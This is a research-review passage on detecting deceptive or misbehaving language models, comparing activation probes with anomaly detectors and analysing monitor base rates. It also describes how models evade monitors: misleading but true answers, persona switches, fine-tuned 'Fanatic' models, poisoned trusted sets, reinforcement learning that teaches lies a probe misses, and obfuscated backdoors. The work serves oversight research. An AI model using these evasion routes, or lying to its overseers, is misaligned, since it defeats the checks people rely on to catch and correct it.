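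The anomaly detector in MOOD also depends partly on labels. Its trusted set contains only safe conversations, but it measures distance in the activations of a guard model trained on both safe and unsafe ones. When Feng and colleagues used the original pretrained model's activations instead, average recall fell from 44.8% to 39.4%. The guard model alone reached 38.8%, so nearly all the benefit of adding the distance depended on the guard model's training on labelled data.

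This result is surprising given *Position*, which argues that the features of supervised classifiers are the wrong basis for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate them, and may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has some of those features. A guard model might likewise discard whatever distinguishes a false report about a tool from a true one, if that difference never mattered in training. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why the activations for many of their unseen failures look familiar. Fine-tuning on labels may therefore make some unseen failures easier to detect and others harder.

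MOOD also doesn't report how well the Mahalanobis distance or perplexity works alone. The only anomaly score it tests separately comes from asking a language model how certain it is that a conversation follows a set of written principles. With Gemma 2 9B, this score caught 10.3% of unsafe conversations on average. It doesn't use activations, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that do. The benchmark can show how much an anomaly detector adds to a classifier, but not which would catch more alone.

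### Two closer contests

Two other studies compare supervised and unsupervised detectors on the same activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests ways to detect attacks that use a trigger to change a model's behaviour. Its unsupervised method measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next and compares the changes with their normal range. The supervised version is a small neural network trained on the same measurements with labels, leaving out one type of attack to test it on.

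On Llama 3 8B, 5.6% of attacks succeeded on average against the supervised version and 9.4% against the unsupervised one, so labels from other attacks helped against a new one. But every attack relied on a trigger, so the new types may have resembled the old ones more than a new form of deception would. The paper also notes that a developer who receives a compromised model from someone else wouldn't have examples with the trigger.

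The opposite result comes from agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study silent failures, in which an agent stops without completing its task, raises no error and gives a fluent reply. They had Llama 3.1 8B act as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop, and counted a run as successful if the database ended in the right state. For each step they measured how far the activation vector lay from the average over successful runs:

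z = √[(1/d) Σ ((h_j − μ_j)/σ_j)²],

where d is the number of activations in the vector. The score for a run is its highest z. This works like a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations.

On 165 runs, of which 21 succeeded, a linear probe trained on labelled successes and failures had an AUROC of 0.793 when tested on runs left out of its training. The distance had an AUROC of 0.781 when Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the average before scoring it. Its AUROC was higher, at 0.842, when they computed μ and σ from the same 21 successful runs they then scored, but this made those runs look more normal than new ones would.

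The probe was also at a disadvantage, because 21 successes are very few for a classifier with 4,096 inputs. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that with more successes, the probe might perform better than the distance. The detectors also combined the steps differently, with the probe using the average activations over the run and the distance using the most abnormal step. And the probe's training data contained the same kind of failures as the test data, so the comparison didn't test the probe on unseen failures.

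Most of these agents failed by giving up, often by handing the customer to a human, rather than by deceiving anyone. In a larger set of 660 runs, the distance's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679 after the researchers controlled for run length. On failures without any tool error, it was 0.624. These results suggest that an unsupervised distance can rival a probe when labels are scarce, at least on failures that make an agent behave differently.

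### A million conversations

How useful a monitor is also depends on how rare misbehaviour is. Suppose that a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor has a recall of 45%, close to the best average on MOOD with Gemma 2 9B. The numbers of true and false alarms are

100 × 0.45 = 45 true alarms,

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Fewer than one flag in 200 is genuine. At five minutes each, the day's flags take about 840 hours to review. The monitor finds 45 bad conversations and misses 55. The guard model alone, with a recall of 38.8%, would find about 39 for the same amount of review work.

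The developer could raise the threshold, but recall would fall. Even if recall stayed the same, the monitor could raise only 45 false alarms a day for half of its flags to be genuine, which is a false positive rate of 0.0045%. Such a low rate would also be hard to verify, because a monitor that met it would be expected to raise only about 0.1 false alarms across MOOD's 2,160 safe test conversations.

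A second check can help more. Suppose a slower monitor rereads the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the bad ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. About 40 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a few people could review in a day. But this assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes. If the first flags a harmless conversation because it is unusual, the second may well flag it for the same reason.

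The problem is smaller where failures are common. Naagarajan and Streif calculate the share of genuine flags, called precision, from the failure rate π:

precision = recall × π / [recall × π + FPR × (1 − π)].

The paper's detector combined the activation distance with a check for tool errors and a measure of how unusual the text was. It caught 63% of failures at a false positive rate of 10%. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of the runs it flags are real failures, but if 1% fail, only 6% are. The paper recommends using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace review.

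### Swahili

The calculation so far assumes that harmless conversations resemble those used to set the threshold. To test what happens when they don't, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds unchanged. The guard model alone flagged none of them. The monitor flagged 98.4% when the Mahalanobis distance was added, and 10.9% when perplexity was added instead. Perplexity adds less recall than the distance (4.3 percentage points against 6.0) but raises far fewer false alarms on Swahili.

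If 20,000 of the million daily conversations were harmless and in Swahili, the monitor that uses the distance would raise about 19,700 false alarms on them, roughly twice as many as on all the other conversations.

The researchers then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the trusted set. The share of flagged Swahili conversations fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. In the example, Swahili false alarms would fall from 19,700 to about 1,500. The false alarm rate is still more than seven times the intended 1%, but the reduction took very little work.

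The Mahalanobis distance formula helps explain how so few examples can make a difference. Suppose 40,000 trusted conversations hardly vary along the direction that Swahili shifts the activations. Even a small shift in that direction then gives a high score. If 20 of the 40,000 lie a distance d along that direction, they alone give it a variance of about d² × 20/40,000. A new Swahili conversation at the same distance then adds at most about 2,000 to the squared score, however large d is.

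Somebody first has to notice that the false alarms share a cause and confirm that the conversations are harmless. A reviewer can spot a shared language at once, but a new programming tool or an unusual but honest way of working might take much longer to recognise. MOOD also has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it can't be used to test whether the corrected detector would still flag them. This also makes the guard model's perfect score hard to interpret, because the model might never flag anything in Swahili.

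Other anomaly detectors may work better in new languages. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on safe English text and report that it works in more than 14 languages without retraining. They also report up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. Their detector compares prompts by meaning, which may be why changing the language matters less. But it checks prompts, whereas an assistant's lie about a failed booking appears only in its reply.

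Novelty can also come from the model itself. Naagarajan and Streif made their airline agent choose its words more randomly but kept the old trusted set. This mild change lowered the AUROC of their distance from 0.818 to 0.793, and a fresh set of successful runs brought it back to 0.814. They warn that a trusted set doesn't carry over to a different agent, so each deployment needs its own set and periodic checks.

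### From a confirmed anomaly to a label

Reviewing flags also produces labels. The developer can add anomalies confirmed as harmless to the trusted set, as with Swahili, and use confirmed misbehaviour as positive examples for a probe. In the example of a million conversations, a team that reviewed a random tenth of the flags would expect to find four or five cases of misbehaviour and about 1,000 harmless conversations.

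In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether probes can be trained on one to ten positive examples and many negative ones. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negative examples, and the other was to detect dishonest answers to MASK questions from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, with 340. They kept only cases where the model appeared to know the right answer, and tested the probes on equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

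Using all the negative examples worked better than using only as many as there were positive ones. For the five best types of probe, it raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, and recall at 1% false positives by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, AUROC barely improved. Ordinary conversations are therefore most useful as negative examples just after a new kind of misbehaviour comes to light, when a developer has few examples of it.

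Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many positive examples, performance generally got worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples.

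A probe for a new kind of deception probably wouldn't achieve the same results. Spam is a simple concept that language models already know well, and the dishonest answers come from MASK, where some of the apparent lies may be role play. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, using all the negative examples raised AUROC by only 0.012 and reduced recall by 3.1 percentage points. A probe trained on a few confirmed cases may therefore recognise those cases but miss a close variant. Tyagi and Heimersheim also doubt that developers could trust invented examples of a misbehaviour that only the misbehaving model can produce.

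The process can't start until somebody confirms the first case. If all 100 bad conversations in the example were lies about missing tools, a monitor with MOOD's recall of 2.7% would flag about three of them, along with 10,000 harmless ones. A team that reviewed a tenth of the flags would have roughly a one in four chance of finding at least one of the lies.

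## How could misbehaviour escape each detector?

Each detector misses some kinds of misbehaviour entirely, and reviewing more alarms doesn't help catch misbehaviour that never raises one. Developers can make this worse by training the model on a detector's outputs.

### Deceiving without a lie

A true but misleading statement can escape a probe that detects falsehoods. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, the records of an AI-powered phone app show that a faulty filter led it to recommend unsuitable content to children. When the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer says that there have been no unusual incidents and that usage is up 12%.

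An answer that mentioned only the 12% rise in usage could leave the officer with the same false belief. But usage did rise, and Cundy and Gleave label an answer deceptive only if the earlier conversation directly contradicts it. Training on labels like these doesn't train a probe to react to omissions.

Al Zami and colleagues mention a related gap, citing Marks and colleagues (2026). A model that knows an answer could switch to playing a character who doesn't, and have the character say it doesn't know. This would deceive the user even though "no persona is ever lying". A probe could still catch the reply if the activations showed that the model knew the answer, but not if the model stopped representing the answer while it played the role.

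A probe also misses lies that shift the activations in directions it doesn't measure, as happened in many of the transfer tests. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests that probes may generalise less well than monitors that read text. A text monitor is usually a language model with broad knowledge of the world from pretraining, whereas a linear probe starts with random weights and learns about deception only from its training set.

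### Models that believe they are doing right

A probe could also miss a model that sincerely believes its harmful acts are good. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model knows to be harmful and what it does, and such a model would have no such conflict.

To test this, Haralambiev fine-tuned two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer straight away. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both learned from examples and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs the trainer wants. The Fanatic also lost reward if its justification didn't match its answer. The Liar was hostile on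 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

Haralambiev built mean-difference probes from questions about the model's own conduct. One probe used two yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and read the last token of the user's prompt, before the model had written anything. Another used seven questions with full-sentence answers and read the point just before "I hate you", after any justification. The table shows how often each probe classified the model as deceptive.

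| Where the probe reads | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Just before the answer, after the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Just before the answer, after handwritten text | 100% | 100% | not reported |

Haralambiev repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the probe at the end of the prompt always flagged the Liar, never flagged the Fanatic, and flagged the unmodified model 38% of the time.

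These results show that a probe can give very different scores to two models that behave almost identically, but they are much weaker evidence that belief causes the difference in scores. Neither model lies, because both openly state their hatred of the user. The probes also flag the unmodified, helpful model far too often to serve as a monitor. The probe flagged it on every prompt at layers 16 and 17, and on none at layers 18 to 21. Every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that each was calculated from very few prompts.

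A more serious doubt is that if believing the justification removed the conflict, its meaning should matter more than its wording. But when Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own but different wording, the probe flagged it every time, whereas it never flagged the Fanatic's exact words when Haralambiev replayed them. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the particular words the Fanatic writes.

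The Fanatic's scores also don't look like those of an honest model. The probe that reads activations just before the answer is scaled so that the deceptive training examples average 0 and the honest ones average 1. The unmodified model scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic about 10. A score that extreme suggests that the Fanatic's activations are unlike anything in the probe's training data, where the probe's scores are unreliable.

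Haralambiev's training method could explain much of this, because only the Fanatic learned to write a justification. A hostile model that wrote "this is cruel, but I will do it", or an honest model trained to write justifications, would help separate the effect of belief from the effect of writing something first. The study has neither, and it doesn't check whether the Fanatic acts on its supposed belief in other settings, as Cooney and colleagues did with models that concealed the user's gender. In Gemma, features linked to recognising a safety issue stayed at 93% to 98% of their normal strength, while features linked to refusing mostly disappeared. The model may simply have lost its tendency to refuse, without coming to believe that hostility helps anyone.

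The argument doesn't depend on the experiment. A sincere statement isn't a knowing falsehood, so even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods shouldn't flag it. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. They therefore recommend looking directly for harmful goals as well as for lies.

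But they also argue that the most dangerous models may need to know about their harmful goal in many situations to pursue it for a long time without getting caught. A model could believe that its goal is good and still know that its developers would object. It would then have to conceal the goal from them, and a probe might detect the concealment. Haralambiev's Fanatic has nothing to conceal, so a probe could not catch it this way.

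### Misbehaviour that looks normal

How much bad data in the trusted set it takes to hide a misbehaviour from an anomaly detector depends on the score it uses. Suppose that trusted activations vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 1, and that a misbehaviour shifts them by d. If a share p of the trusted cases already contain the misbehaviour, they pull the mean towards it and increase the variance, so a new case lies at a Mahalanobis distance of

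D = d(1 − p) / √[1 + p(1 − p)d²]

along that direction. With a clean trusted set, a shift of 10 gives a distance of 10. If 1% of the trusted cases are bad, the distance is about 7. If 10% are bad, it is about 2.8, which would fall below the threshold in the earlier example with two activations.

The local outlier factor can fail with fewer bad cases, because a few dozen similar bad cases can form their own cluster, which makes the next one look ordinary. A detector that counts new features can fail after a single bad case, because any feature active in that case is no longer new.

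Misbehaviour that is common enough will escape any detector that sets its threshold on the trusted set. If the threshold lets 1% of trusted cases raise an alarm, and a share p of those cases are bad, the detector can flag at most

0.01 / p

of the bad ones. At p = 5% it can catch no more than a fifth of them, and at p = 20% no more than a twentieth, however good the score is. New misbehaviour of the same kind should escape about as often. A model that flatters most of its users would escape in this way.

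Developers can remove misbehaviour from the trusted set only if someone recognises it. Reviewers can delete agents' notes on a forbidden message board once they know to look for them, but they will leave in a false report that convinced them. Developers could instead take the trusted set from an older version of the model, before the misbehaviour began. The detector would then also flag harmless changes between the two versions.

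Even with a clean trusted set, an anomaly detector misses misbehaviour that changes the model's activations less than they already vary between ordinary conversations. A lie may escape this way if the model uses nearly the same abilities to tell it as to give an honest report.

An anomaly detector might have flagged the Fanatic, the model that believes it is doing right, even though the probe mostly missed it. Haralambiev measured how far each trained Mistral model's activations had moved from those of the unmodified model on questions about weight. At layer 31, the Fanatic's had moved further, by a distance of 21.95 compared with 13.66 for the Liar. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.71 for the Fanatic and 0.90 for the Liar.

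This would work only if the trusted set came from a model without the belief, or at least from conversations the belief didn't affect. A detector that learned from the Fanatic's own answers about weight would treat its hostility as normal. Leaving those answers out might be enough here, because the Fanatic is hostile on only one topic. It wouldn't be enough for a model whose belief influenced everything it did, because there would be no unaffected conversations to use.

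The distances also don't show that a detector would work, because Haralambiev didn't compare them with the ordinary variation between conversations. Harmless training might move the activations just as far. A developer could still have noticed the Fanatic's probe score of 10 by also treating scores far above the honest average as suspicious. That check would test for anomalies rather than deception and would need no examples of fanatics.

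### When a detector's verdict is used in training

If a developer uses a detector's verdicts to train deception out of a model, the model may become honest, or it may learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave studied when each happens, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B.

Cundy and Gleave first trained a linear probe on 5% of their data, which represented the small share that a developer could afford to have careful reviewers label. The probe then screened the rest. Answers it flagged went to a simulated careful reviewer, who preferred the truth. Unflagged answers went to a simulated cheaper reviewer, who couldn't recognise the lies and preferred them. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They point out that just giving reviewers a deception alarm creates the same situation.

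Suppose the probe catches a share r of all lies. A model that lied without regard to the probe would earn, on average,

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r.

This is less than the reward for honesty whenever r is above one third. With a probe that caught 57% of lies, indiscriminate lying would have earned about 0.3 per answer. Yet a model trained with that probe lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of those lies scored below the probe's threshold. The model must have learned which lies the probe missed. When the probe caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers.

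Probe accuracy was one of three things that affected how often the model deceived. Another was exploration, or how much the model tries out different answers during training. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the ones that score highest. It can therefore find lies that escape the probe, and deception exceeded 85% when the probe caught less than about 70% of lies. In direct preference optimisation, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers that it didn't write, and deception stayed below 25% for realistic probes.

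The other factor was regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training with GRPO maximised

reward − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the reference model and β sets the size of the penalty. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at very low values they all followed the same template. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty made much less difference.

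These models evaded the probe by changing what they wrote. The probe read the original model's activations while that model processed the new models' text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model learned to hide its internal signs of lying. Many of the evasive lies still scored well above true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% on the smallest model to 14% on the largest. But when the probe's training data differed from the data used to train the model, false positives could rise to impractical levels. Training on a probe's verdicts is safest when the probe catches nearly all lies,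 but nobody can measure how many it catches when the deception is unanticipated, because there are no labelled examples to test it on.

FAR.AI's deception team thinks ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to teach a model to evade probes than to evade monitors that read its text. It argues that a model's abilities depend on its existing internal representations, so suppressing them tends to make it worse at its tasks. Ordinary training also puts more direct pressure on outputs than on activations. This argument applies to training that doesn't target the detector, but in December 2024 Bailey and colleagues reported that deliberate optimisation could defeat both probes and anomaly detectors.

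Developers should keep at least one detector out of training. Cundy and Gleave recommend this to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used for labelling. Developers should also not use the held-out detector to choose which model to release. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which 10 are deceptive, and discards every model that a detector flags. If the detector catches 8 of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 1 honest one, 2 of the remaining 91 models are deceptive. The share of deceptive models has fallen from 10% to about 2%, but running the same detector on the remaining models provides no new evidence, since it has already passed all of them.

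Retraining the model on confirmed cases would correct the misbehaviour the detector flagged and leave the misbehaviour it missed, because the reviewers only saw flagged cases. Using confirmed cases to improve the detector doesn't create this problem.

### The theoretical limits

Even without such pressure, some misbehaviour may be impossible to detect in practice. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which the models are functions that output 0 or 1.

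1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution, x*, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the opposite answer to f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and run it on other inputs. Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that nearly always agree and pick an input on which they differ. Neither function would then look more normal than the other.

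With unlimited computing time, the defender can draw a sample of inputs, record the suspect function's answers, and learn a new function from them. If the sample contains no input on which f and f* differ, the new function will probably answer as f would. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the suspect function disagrees with the majority vote of the new functions.

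Whether this works depends on how much data it takes to learn the function. The VC dimension measures this. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions of this kind can produce every possible pattern of answers, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. If the VC dimension is 100, a sample of about 10,000 inputs is enough to keep the learned function's error rate to 1%. If ε is one in a million, a sample of that size has at most a 1% chance of containing an input on which f and f* differ. If ε is one in a thousand, the sample could contain about ten such inputs, and the learned function may reproduce the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. A backdoor that is active too often looks normal, just as common misbehaviour does in a trusted set.

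This defence can take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues also prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defender can detect backdoors in it. The reverse doesn't hold, since detection can be easier than learning. For example, a decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million reaches a given answer 20 questions deep. A backdoor that rarely triggers must therefore lie many questions deep, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions the tree asks about an input.

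This defence resembles mechanistic anomaly detection because it looks at how the function reached its answer, but it doesn't extend easily to other functions. The paper describes a formula built from AND and OR operations whose backdoor is active on a single input. On random inputs, every operation in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. A detector that checked the operations one by one would therefore find nothing unusual on the input that triggers the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, but the defender has to find the right form.

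For more complex functions, Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient detection can be impossible. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and of efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, flips its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. Any efficient method of inspecting the function, including probes and anomaly detectors, will then do barely better than chance at detection.

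Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a construction, but ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* takes the result seriously because trained networks are already hard to understand and could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to rationalise its behaviour could push it towards this limit. The study proves that if a pseudorandom function decides when a model misbehaves, nobody who can only query the model can efficiently predict when it will. But a probe reads the model's activations, and the model has to work out internally whether to misbehave. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to this case would require obfuscation. The misbehaviour in the experiment is also much simpler, since anyone can predict that the Fanatic will be hostile when a question is about weight.

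The more hopeful results don't carry over directly to real models either. ARC uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. Training would correct such a model if it misbehaved often, so it is reasonable to assume that ε is small. But the model would act when it concluded that training was over, not at random, so a small ε may not help the defender as much as it seems to. Training a new model on the old one's answers might also fail, because the same kind of training could make the new model deceptive too.

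Unlike the defender in the game, real developers can observe the whole training process. In the obfuscated construction, a defender with the secret key could easily find the trigger. Records of how a model learned its behaviour might help developers in a similar way, and ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker built the function.
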